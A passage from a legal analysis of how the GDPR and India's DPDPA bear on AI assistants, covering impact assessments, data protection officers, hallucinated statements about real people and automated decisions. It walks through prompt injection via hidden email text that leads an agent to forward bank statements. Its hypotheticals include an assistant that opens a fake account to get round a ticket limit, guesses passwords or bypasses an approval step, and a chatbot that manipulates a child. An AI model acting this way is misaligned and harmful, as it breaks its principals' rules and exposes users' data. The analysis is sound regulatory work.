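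| Which risks | Risks from the processing to data subjects' rights and freedoms | Risks to data principals' rights | Harms to the fundamental rights of people the use is likely to affect |
| Is a test of the model compulsory? | Not expressly | Not for the DPIA, though a separate provision requires checks on algorithmic software | No; the deployer works from the provider's information |
| Who sees the result | The regulator, if the risk stays high or it asks | The Data Protection Board, which receives the significant observations | The market surveillance authority |
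| What follows from a bad result | The controller must reduce the risk or consult the regulator, which can ban the processing | The company must manage the risk; the Board has no set response | The deployer must plan for the harms; the authority has no set response |

### A short DPIA for the assistant

Most organisations start from a template. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) gives public bodies one for Copilot, broadly following a sample from the Irish DPC. This saves customers work because Microsoft knows its own data flows, but as the seller it has little reason to draw attention to its product's faults. The UK's ICO wrote its own, and the first draft, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Yacomine, 2024), is 169 pages long.

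A's could be much shorter. With invented figures, the first two parts might read:

1. *Processing and purpose.* The assistant reads and sends email and places orders for 200,000 customers in the EU. For each request, A's software searches the customer's mailbox and sends the relevant messages to B's model, which drafts replies and proposes actions. The messages contain data about customers and their correspondents, sometimes including health data. A deletes its copies after 24 hours.
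2. *Necessity and proportionality.* The assistant cannot move an appointment without reading the messages about it. It does not need the rest of the mailbox, so A allows it to open at most 20 messages per request. A relies on its contract for customers' data and on legitimate interests for correspondents' data. It has found no Article 9 exception for correspondents' health data.

The third and fourth parts, the risks and the measures, fit in a table:

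| Risk | Likelihood and severity | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email contains hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards other people's messages to the attacker | Likely, severe | The customer must approve every message to a new address | Medium |
| The assistant repeats a correspondent's health details to someone else | Possible, severe | A filter flags health details, and the customer sees each draft | Medium |
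| B keeps the messages or trains on them | Unlikely, serious | The contract forbids it, and A audits B every year | Low |
| The assistant misreports what a correspondent wrote | Likely, moderate | Every summary links to the original message | Low |

The DPIA usefully exposes the risk to correspondents. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot* cites EchoLeak, an attack from June 2025, as evidence that the labels marking documents as sensitive in Microsoft's product can fail. The approval step, A's answer to the first risk, changes what the assistant does and not just how A stores data. The last sentence of part 2 is awkward for A because it records that A lacks an Article 9 exception. Having written that down, A should not launch until it has solved the problem, and a regulator that later asks for the DPIA will see that A knew about it.

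An impact assessment can miss some kinds of misconduct by an AI assistant. Suppose a customer asks the assistant for six concert tickets, and the seller allows four per person. The assistant buys four, opens a second account under an invented name and buys two more. It has exposed nobody's data, and the customer's card details went only to the seller she intended. A could complete all four parts of the assessment conscientiously without considering this, because none of them covers whether the assistant obeys the rules while pursuing a task. To check that, A would have to give the assistant tasks in which cheating helps it succeed and watch what it does. Article 35 does not expressly require such a test.

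Other forbidden methods do fall within the DPIA's scope. If the assistant guessed the friend's password to check his calendar, it would be accessing his data without authority. If it bypassed the approval step to finish a job sooner, the first risk in the table would return to its original level. But A would list these possibilities only if it already suspected that the model might behave this way, and without tests it would have to guess their likelihood.

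### The Dutch assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Controllers can keep their DPIAs private, so outsiders can judge only the few that organisations publish. These are probably better than average, since few organisations would publish a careless one. The most informative for AI is the assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools. Its first version, in December 2024, found four high risks.

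Privacy-Web's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's* reports that SURF advised its members not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot for the time being because of privacy risks. It was unclear what Microsoft collected about people's use of Copilot, and Microsoft's replies to people who asked for their data were incomplete and incomprehensible. Copilot was also likely to generate false or incomplete personal data, which users would not notice because they trusted it too much.

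SURF, Microsoft and the Dutch government's office for managing large suppliers then negotiated. On 11 September 2025 SURF announced a revised assessment, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the revision, lists two medium risks and nine low ones in *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). One medium risk is inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's replies. The other is that Microsoft keeps coded data about people's use for 18 months.

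Microsoft responded that the four high risks "have now been mitigated or reduced" and that customers can use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR. The ratings support the first claim, but Privacy Company says the low risks are low only if each institution takes the recommended measures, which include blocking Copilot's access to the search engine Bing and seriously monitoring the quality of work done with it. SURF still urged restraint and planned to reassess the risks after six months. It warned that the medium risks could become high if Microsoft did too little.

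This is fairly good evidence that a DPIA can change a product. The DPIA also covered the model's answers, because false statements about people are a data protection problem. However, DPIAs may not make AI safer in general. The assessors worried that Microsoft's filters for harmful content and "workplace harms" might wrongly remove information about people, and they wanted customers to be able to adjust the filters or turn them off. They may have been right about a university's needs, but an assessor mainly concerned with dangerous answers might have asked for stricter filters.

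SURF also had advantages that most deployers lack. It hired specialists and bargained alongside the Dutch government for a whole sector. If A found four high risks in B's service, A could complain, switch suppliers or stop using the product, but it could hardly expect B to redesign its model.

A regulator can partly make up for this. Ireland's Data Protection Commission sees far more company documents in its pre-launch reviews than any outsider does. Its September 2026 report has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls. But the issue it raised most often with AI companies was transparency, so even with its expertise and access, the regulator has often asked for clearer notices before launch.

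### How far "rights and freedoms" extends

One could argue that the gaps come from timidly drafted DPIAs and that the law already covers AI harms. Article 35 refers to rights and freedoms, not to privacy. Recital 75 of the GDPR mentions discrimination, financial loss, damage to reputation and physical harm. The 2017 guidelines add freedom of speech, thought and movement. Almost any serious harm from AI violates somebody's rights, so a proper DPIA would have to consider all such harms.

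This is largely correct for harms that a system does to the people whose data it uses. A bank must consider whether its scoring model discriminates. A company whose chatbot remembers months of a lonely user's conversations should consider whether the chatbot might use them in ways that deepen her delusions or keep her talking, since it would be harming her with her own data. If deployers leave such harms out of their DPIAs, the fault lies with them rather than with the statute.

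The argument is much weaker for harm to other people. Under Article 35(1), a risk to "natural persons", which includes any individual, triggers the duty to carry out an impact assessment. But Article 35(7), which lists what the assessment must contain, refers to the risks to "data subjects". If a chatbot tells a user how to make a toxic gas and a neighbour breathes it, the neighbour is not a data subject. The concert-ticket seller in the earlier example is a company, so it has no rights under the GDPR.

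The prompt's link to an identifiable person played no part in the injury, because the chatbot would have given the same instructions to someone it could not identify. That is so even if, as a defender of the broad reading could argue, the prompt is personal data and the injury resulted from processing it to produce the instructions. The broad reading would also make a hardware shop assess the risk that a customer will fall off a ladder she bought, because the shop processes her personal data when it emails her the receipt, and nobody thinks data protection law requires that.

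## Data protection officers and their counterparts in AI law

An impact assessment has little effect unless someone in the company presses its findings on management. The GDPR gives much of that job to the data protection officer (DPO), an expert who advises an organisation and monitors its compliance from inside. The law protects DPOs from pressure by their employers but does not let them stop a product. AI law gives comparable jobs to other people, who have different powers and weaker guarantees of independence.

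### What a European DPO does

Under Article 37 of the GDPR, every public authority must appoint a DPO, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. A private organisation must do so if its core activities involve monitoring people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or processing special category data or criminal records on a large scale. The duty applies to processors as well as controllers. A would be wise to appoint a DPO, because its assistant reads private emails, including health details, on a large scale.

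The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor, but must have expert knowledge of data protection law. Article 39 requires the DPO, at a minimum, to tell the company and its staff what the law requires, monitor whether they comply, advise on DPIAs when asked, and deal with the regulator.

Article 38 protects the DPO's position. The company must involve the DPO in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and give the DPO resources and access to its processing operations. It may not instruct the DPO on how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for carrying them out. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management.

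Suppose B is about to launch its own assistant, and tests reveal two faults. The assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in hostile emails and forwards customers' messages to strangers. The model behind it also gives detailed help to a tester who pretends to be making a nerve agent. B's DPO can tell the chief executive that launching with the first fault would breach the GDPR, and no manager may order her to soften that advice.

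The chief executive can still launch over the DPO's objection because, as the legal commentary *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)* explains, a DPO monitors and advises but cannot give orders or enforce compliance. Her strongest option is to consult the regulator, and EU regulators' 2017 guidelines confirm that her duty of confidentiality does not prevent her from doing so. The regulator can ban the processing. The nerve agent falls outside her statutory tasks because it is not a data protection problem.

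Her protection against dismissal is also limited. It covers only dismissal for doing her job, so B could give another reason for removing her, and she would have to argue in court that the real reason was her advice. According to the EDPS's *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025), DPOs in the EU's own institutions serve terms of three to five years, and an institution needs the EDPS's consent to dismiss one. The GDPR gives a company's DPO neither safeguard.

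### X-FAB Dresden and conflicts of interest

A DPO may hold another job in the same organisation if it does not create a conflict of interests. The leading ruling on what counts as such a conflict is the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC chaired the works council, which represents employees, at X-FAB, a German company. In 2015, X-FAB and other companies in its group also made him their DPO. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the data protection authority in the state of Thuringia, and he sued to keep the position.

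Under German law, a company that was obliged to appoint a DPO can dismiss that DPO only for "just cause", even if the reason has nothing to do with the DPO's work. The CJEU held that a country may give DPOs this extra protection, as long as it doesn't keep a DPO who lacks the necessary skills or independence in the post. It also held that a DPO may not have duties that involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the DPO has to review those decisions independently. National courts must decide case by case whether a DPO has such duties. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled against FC, who was both DPO and works council chair, because the chair helps decide what employee data the council requests and how it uses them.

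The same test applies to a DPO who also leads AI governance, whatever her job title. If A's DPO reviews plans for the assistant, checks them against the AI Act and reports to the board, her AI role is roughly the same as her data protection role. But if she chooses the model, decides which emails the assistant may open or sets how long it retains them, she determines the methods of processing and cannot independently review her own choices.

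It is harder to say whether a DPO may vote on the committee that approves AI products. A DPO who approves a launch shares responsibility for it and has a reason to defend it later. A veto limited to legal grounds is arguably acceptable, because refusing an unlawful product is not the same as designing one. The ruling does not resolve this question, but it suggests that the DPO's lack of power is partly deliberate, since someone who decides whether processing goes ahead is less able to criticise it.

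*AI Officer and DPO*, published by EFDPO, a European federation of DPOs, recommends appointing one person to promote the use of AI and another to make sure the organisation follows the rules. It describes the DPO as the "natural candidate" for the second job. The federation has an interest in its members getting that work, but its proposed division is consistent with X-FAB.

### The Indian DPO

India's DPDPA requires only Significant Data Fiduciaries to appoint a DPO, under section 10, which is not yet in force. Other data fiduciaries, probably including A, need only publish contact details for someone who can answer questions about how they process personal data.

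The Indian DPO must be an individual based in India, answer to the company's board of directors or a similar body, and serve as the contact point for grievances. These rules are useful against a foreign company because they give customers and officials a named person in the country to approach, who has direct access to the company's leadership.

But section 10 also makes the DPO the company's representative under the Act. It does not require the DPO to monitor compliance, which is closer to the job of the separate independent auditor. It also does not bar the company from instructing the DPO, protect the DPO from dismissal or prohibit conflicts of interest. The head of B's assistant business could apparently serve as B's DPO in India, but almost certainly not in Europe under X-FAB.

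### How DPOs work in practice

Twenty-five European regulators investigated in 2023 whether DPOs had the position the law requires, and the EDPB published the results in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The regulators received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs. The European figures are averages or medians of the national results, so a country with ten answers counts as much as one with 10,257.

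Across regulators' surveys of the private sector, an average of 91% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient, compared with 66% in surveys of the public sector. In the median country, fewer than half of DPOs worked full time.

The findings on independence are more worrying. In the median country, 14% of respondents reported that the DPO received instructions on how to do the job, which Article 38 forbids. About 17% reported that the DPO took part in decisions about processing, the kind of conflict at issue in X-FAB. In four countries, at least 30% did not expect the DPO to report to top management at all. Reports of dismissal or punishment were rare, at no more than 4.35% in any country.

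These figures probably make the situation look better than it is, because most of the answers came from the organisations whose compliance was being assessed. On average, 61% of organisations thought they followed their DPO's opinions very well, but only 47% of DPOs thought so. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups came mostly from different countries, but the gap is consistent with the EDPB's warning that organisations may have presented themselves favourably.

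Breaking the rules on DPOs carries the same maximum fine as skipping a required DPIA. Many of the cases the EDPB lists concern public bodies that had failed to appoint a DPO, such as 22 French municipalities. The Dutch regulator mostly treated a DPO's poor position within an organisation as an aggravating factor in cases about other breaches.

DPOs have since taken on AI work. CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 2,390 French DPOs. Among those whose organisations used or planned to use AI, 55% already had AI Act compliance in their remit, and 71% wanted DPOs to be responsible for checking it. Only 27% felt they knew the Act well. Some DPOs objected that the Act never mentions them and that their GDPR work already takes up all their time.

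That objection is understandable, because many DPOs have little support. Of the respondents, 77% worked without a team, 66% had no budget and 85% had received no training in AI. These averages are a poor guide to frontier AI companies, however, because many respondents worked part time as DPOs in small organisations. The most specialised group, 16% of the sample, worked mostly in organisations with at least 1,000 staff. In that group, 93% had a budget, but only 31% had any AI training.

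### The people AI law puts in charge

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At a bank that scores loan applicants, the overseer might be an experienced loan officer who reviews the software's recommendations. This duty, like the FRIA, will apply to such uses from December 2027. B's assistant is not a high-risk system, so it needs no such overseer.

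The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies that make the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as a model helping someone make chemical weapons. The Code describes an arrangement in which a board committee supervises the work, senior executives manage the risks, and an auditor or similar body checks whether the safeguards are adequate. The executive who monitors these risks cannot also run research or product development, a separation much like the one X-FAB requires for DPOs.

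California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies partly on whistleblowers. It bars frontier developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It gives these employees no new authority over the product.

### Who sees the test results

B's DPO has a right to the results on leaked emails, because they concern the processing of personal data, but no equivalent right to the results on nerve agents. In practice, many DPOs take no part in testing. In the CNIL survey, 42% reported taking part in AI projects from start to finish, while only 14% named the testing and validation stage. About a third found AI systems hard to audit.

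The bank's overseer works mainly from the provider's instructions for use, which must include the system's tested accuracy and known risks, but she has no right to the full test records. The Code comes closest to covering B's second fault, because signatories must evaluate their models for systemic risks and give the people responsible for those risks the information they need. SB 53 gives employees no right to see tests, though those whose job is to assess catastrophic risks will normally have seen some.

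### Who can halt a release

The overseer has the most direct power, but only over one organisation's use of a system. A high-risk system must allow her to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it, for example with a stop button. If the scoring tool rejects every applicant from one neighbourhood, she can override those decisions. If the bank has reason to think the tool poses a serious enough risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use. The overseer cannot stop the provider from selling the same tool to other banks.

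Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. That commitment could keep B's model off the market until B fixes the second fault. But the company makes that judgment itself, and its managers benefit from an early launch. The Code does not require a signatory to give anyone outside management a veto, and SB 53 does not give one to the employees it protects. An employee who finds the same fault can only report it and hope that someone with authority acts.

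### Who is safe after objecting

A DPO has the broadest protection for ordinary disagreement. If B's DPO advises against the launch, B may not punish her for the advice, even if it turns out to be too cautious. She does not have to show that anyone broke the law to be protected.

The AI Act gives overseers no such protection. If a bank moved a loan officer to another job because she overrode the software too often, she would have to rely on ordinary employment law. She would be better protected if she reported a breach, because the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act through the proper channels with reasonable grounds. The directive also covers breaches of data protection law, so it adds to the protection DPOs already have. The Code lists protection from retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture, including for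 workers who take concerns about systemic risks to the authorities.

SB 53 protects fewer people and fewer kinds of disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

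A safety researcher at B who reports the nerve agent results to the attorney general would probably qualify. If she reported only the leaking emails, she would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

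## Data protection duties that bear on what an AI system says or decides

The GDPR and the DPDPA contain duties about accuracy, automated decisions, children and security. A deployer can breach some of these through a single answer from its model, or through its agent following instructions in a single email. These duties come closer than any others in either law to regulating model behaviour, whereas data protection officers and impact assessments affect an AI system only through the people who act on them. Regulators have seldom enforced the duties to control how models behave.

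### False statements about real people

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account its purposes for processing the data. Articles 16 and 17 give the data subject rights to correction and, in some circumstances, erasure. A chatbot's statement about a real person is personal data even when it is false, so these provisions apply when a model hallucinates, or confidently invents facts, about a real person.

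noyb has brought two complaints on this point against OpenAI. It filed one in Austria in April 2024, about a minor error. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for Max Schrems, noyb's founder, when it could have told users that it did not know. According to The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for ‘uncorrectable errors’* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. It could only block certain prompts, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports.

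The other complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and had received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly, and the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with Norway's regulator in March, states that OpenAI answered his objection with a "template-answer". noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, until it produced accurate results about him, and also suggested a fine.

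OpenAI warns users that its output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb treats that warning as an admission that the product cannot comply with the accuracy principle. One of noyb's lawyers argued, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer.

OpenAI could rely on two phrases in Article 5. The first ties accuracy to the purpose of the processing, which helps when someone asks for a comic story about a politician and does not expect facts, but not in Holmen's case, because a person who asks who somebody is wants a true answer. The second, "every reasonable step", helps OpenAI more, since no developer knows how to stop a model from ever inventing things. To rule on it, a regulator would have to decide which precautions a developer can reasonably take when building a model, which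 would be a decision about model behaviour.

No regulator has yet made that decision in either case. The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement, then concluded that the case was not its alone to decide. The Irish DPC passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and had not decided it by that December, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In the Norwegian case, noyb tried to keep the complaint away from Ireland by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real influence over the model. It found 22 employees there on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer support. The DPC still became the lead authority, and noyb listed the case as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

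An older complaint by the Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik also concerns invented biographical details. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* found in March 2026 that Italy's regulator was the only one in Europe to have published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

### What a company can change after a complaint

The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a settled complaint from someone who had asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training. OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person. It said it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and did not find it. It then promised to filter the complainant's verified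 data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

The complainant had told OpenAI they were still dissatisfied but did not reply when the DPC asked whether they accepted the outcome, so the DPC treated the complaint as resolved. OpenAI's promises covered future models but did not change the existing one.

Filtering the training data would not have helped Holmen much either, because the murders never happened and the model's account of them presumably did not come from a document. The model produced words that were likely to follow a question about an unfamiliar Norwegian. A company therefore has to change how the model responds to such questions.

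The quickest remedy is an output filter, a program that looks for a name in the prompt or the reply and blocks the answer. A filter for Holmen's full name would block the answer to the question he asked, but it might miss a question that described him without naming him. A filter for a common name would also block answers about other people who share it. And a filter only suppresses statements, while a right to correction should lead to a true one. Olejnik recounts that OpenAI at one point tried to satisfy his requests by blocking output about him, and he thought this misunderstood what he had asked for.

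"Machine unlearning" changes the model itself. The developer adjusts the weights to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted information, usually while training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. This makes sense for a memorised phone number, but the number may still come out if a user words the prompt differently, and a strong adjustment can damage related knowledge. It is also hard to show that the information has gone. For an invented story, there may be no particular training data to unlearn. The developer could instead fine-tune the model on true statements about Holmen, as noyb's request implies, but this would require collecting more data about him, and doing so for every private person in Europe would be absurd.

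Web search has worked better in his case. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could look people up online, and heise online reports that the murder story no longer appeared, but noyb pointed out that the original conversation still existed. A search gives the model real text to draw on, but many private people have no web page about them. For them, the most useful change would be to train the model to respond that it has no information about someone. This would protect people who never complain because they never learn what a chatbot has told a stranger about them. If the DPC held that Article 5 requires such training, the ruling would affect far more answers than an order to correct one man's biography.

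Even a strict ruling would cover only statements about identifiable living people, so the accuracy principle would not apply to a chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose of a common medicine.

### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

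A company may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special category data.

The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions. The German court handling her case saw that if the lender alone was treated as making a decision, SCHUFA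 would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of lending practice, in which a low score nearly always led to a refusal.

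The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) then dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding twelve months to check hers against.

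The CJEU held that the company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure.

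### A lender that follows a model's score

Suppose a lender pays a scoring firm to rate each of its 1,000 monthly loan applicants from 0 to 100. In one month, 200 applicants score below 40. Loan officers spend about a minute on each of these files and refuse 196 of the applicants, including a woman who scored 37.

Refusing credit is significant enough for Article 22, since recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The officer's signature makes little difference, because a lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores draws strongly on the score. The scoring firm has therefore made an automated decision and needs one of Article 22's exceptions. It has no contract with the applicant and probably no explicit consent from her, which leaves authorisation by law. The German court in the SCHUFA case seriously doubted that Germany's provision on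 credit scoring was good enough.

The applicant can ask for an explanation. A useful one might show her that two late payments in 2025 lowered her score by nine points, and that without them she would have scored 46 and passed. She might then discover that the late payments belonged to someone with the same name, a mistake she could not have found from her score of 37 alone.

Article 22 probably does not apply if the officers instead spend half an hour on each file, ask for recent payslips and approve 80 of the 200 low scorers, because the score is then one consideration among several. The CJEU did not set a percentage, so a lender that approves 20 of the 200 cannot be sure whether Article 22 applies.

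Suppose the lender drops the scoring firm and has B's frontier model read each application and recommend a decision. B runs the model on the lender's instructions and does not sell scores of its own, so the lender is the controller and has to comply with Article 22. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but the model's fluent paragraph about the late payments might not describe what influenced the recommendation, and the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". The lender would do better to run the application again with the late payments removed and see whether the recommendation changes. It could also change only the applicant's postcode. If the recommendation then changes, the postcode influenced it, even though the model's stated reasons did not include it.

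Article 22 can push a deployer to investigate how its model reaches decisions and to appoint someone who can overrule it. It does not guarantee a good decision, since the human reviewer may agree with a bad score. It also covers little of what assistants and chatbots do. Picking a florist does not significantly affect anyone in the legal sense, and most answers to users' questions are not decisions about a person. The article will matter more for agents that reject job applicants for employers or turn down claims for insurers.

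### Accurate data for decisions in India

India's DPDPA has no counterpart to Article 22. The Indian law firm King Stubb & Kasiva confirms in *How Does the DPDP Act Regulate AI Training and Automated Decision-Making* that the Act contains no general ban on fully automated decisions, no right to have a person review them and no standalone right to an explanation.

It does have a rule about the data that go into decisions. Under section 8(3), a data fiduciary must ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them for a decision affecting the data principal or disclose them to another data fiduciary. "Ensure" is stronger than the GDPR's "every reasonable step", but the duty is narrower, because Article 5 of the GDPR applies even when neither use is likely.

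If the lender were in India and refused the applicant because of a namesake's late payments, it would breach section 8(3). If the late payments were hers and the model gave them far too much weight, the data would be accurate, so the section would not help her. It is unclear whether a wrong prediction would breach the section. A score of 37 is data about her, but it expresses a probability, so it is not false merely because she would have repaid the loan.

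A language model could cause a clearer breach. Suppose the lender asks B's model to summarise her file, and the summary falsely states that she once went bankrupt. The summary is inaccurate personal data, and the lender intends to base a decision on it, so section 8(3) would apply directly to the hallucination. The section would not normally apply to the same false statement in a casual chat, unless the deployer expected someone to use it for a decision, for instance because it sold the chatbot to recruiters.

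### India's rule on algorithmic software

Rule 13(3) of India's 2025 rules looks more ambitious. It requires Significant Data Fiduciaries to use due diligence to verify that their technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are "not likely to pose a risk to the rights of Data Principals".

"Due diligence" generally means the care a sensible company would take in the same position. A company that tested its software properly would not breach the rule just because it missed a rare fault, but one that never tested it would have no defence. For an AI product, due diligence would presumably include testing before launch and after each major update, keeping the results, and fixing any faults they reveal. The rule does not specify any test or require the company to publish anything.

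The disagreement is about which risks count. On the broad reading, they include most ways an algorithm can wrong someone. Mali (2025), in *DPDP Rules 2025*, lists discriminatory profiling, manipulation and automated decisions without human review among the risks the provision covers. In Mali's example, an online shop tests whether its product recommendations lead to discriminatory prices. The structure of the rule gives this reading some support. It deals with impact assessments and audits in separate paragraphs, so the paragraph about algorithms should add something to them. If that paragraph covers manipulation, a designated company would have to check whether its assistant exploits information about a user to sell her things.

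King Stubb & Kasiva warn against treating it as a general duty to assess every AI system for fairness. The wording supports their reading. As with the Indian DPIA, "rights" most naturally means the rights the Act grants, which do not include freedom from manipulation. The rule covers software for "hosting, display, uploading, modification, publishing, transmission, storage, updating or sharing" of personal data. That list omits "use", which appears in the Act's definition of processing, and closely follows India's 2021 rules for online platforms. The drafters may have been thinking more about social media than about models that advise people or make decisions.

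The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail, partly because a ministry cannot use rules to create duties that the Act does not support. But even this reading could cause problems for a company that deploys a language model. If a user has a right to correct her data and the company's software makes that impossible, the software poses a risk to that right. OpenAI told Schrems that it could not correct his birth date. A designated company that gave an Indian user the same answer would have to explain how it had verified that its software posed no such risk.

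### Children's well-being

Section 9(2) is the Indian provision closest to a general rule about harmful AI, but it protects only children, whom the Act defines as anyone under eighteen. It forbids a data fiduciary to process personal data in a way likely to cause "any detrimental effect on the well-being of a child". Section 9 also requires a parent's verifiable consent and bans tracking children and targeting advertisements at them. The government may exempt some organisations, such as schools and clinics, from the rules on consent and tracking, but not from section 9(2). The maximum penalty is 200 crore rupees, about $24 million.

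A lonely fifteen-year-old might talk every night to a companion chatbot, a product that plays the part of a friend or partner. Through the chatbot, the company might use her personal data, such as the fact that she has fallen out with her classmates, to tell her that nobody else understands her and ask her to stay whenever she tries to leave. Section 9(2) would prohibit this even with a parent's consent, because the replies are likely to harm her. In effect, the company owes her part of the duty of loyalty that parliament did not impose for adults.

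The section is hard to apply, partly because the Act does not define well-being. Read literally, "any detrimental effect" could include the disappointment of a child whose homework app gives her a low mark, so the Data Protection Board will have to set a reasonable threshold. The harm must also come from processing personal data. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous answer to everyone who asks a question, the deployer can argue that the child's data did not contribute to the harm, though this argument is weaker when the chatbot has access to her age and history. A deployer can also claim that it did not know the user was a child.

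In February 2023, Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the data of Italian users of its companion chatbot, Replika. Age was central to the case, and the Garante was worried because tests and reviews had shown Replika giving sexual or otherwise unsuitable replies to people who might be children. Users needed only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account, and the app did not block those who said they were under age.

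When the Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, however, it relied on more familiar duties. Luka had not identified a valid legal ground for its processing, its privacy notice was inadequate, and it had no working age check even though it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante also found faults in the age checks Luka later introduced. These findings could keep children away from Replika, which would be valuable, but they set no standard for how a companion should talk to its permitted users. An adult as lonely as the fifteen-year-old gains only a better privacy notice and a clearer legal ground for the processing.

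### An agent that obeys a hostile email

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a controller must build the data protection principles into a product from the planning stage, and the product's default settings must limit processing to what is necessary for each purpose. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including regular testing. What both articles require depends partly on the state of the art and the cost of implementation.

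These duties matter most for agents. Suppose A's customer asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail, which includes an email that looks like a delivery notice. The sender has hidden an instruction in it, in white text on a white background, to find her bank statements and forward them to an outside address. A's software adds the email to her request, and B's model receives both as one stretch of text. The model has no fully reliable way to distinguish her instruction from the attacker's, so it searches for the statements and sends them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

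The leak does not automatically prove that A broke the law. In December 2023, in a case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the CJEU held that a successful attack is not enough to show that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. A would struggle to prove this if it let the assistant send mail to unknown addresses without asking, since this kind of attack has been public knowledge for years. It would have a respectable defence if it kept to its DPIA's limits on new addresses and on how many messages the assistant can open per request, and regularly tested the assistant with hostile emails.

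All of these measures change how the assistant acts. A could go further and prevent the assistant from sending anything while it handles mail from strangers. Article 32 also binds processors such as B, so a regulator could ask B how it trains its model to ignore instructions inside documents and how often attacks succeed in its tests. Article 32 comes closer than most of the GDPR to setting a standard for the model itself.

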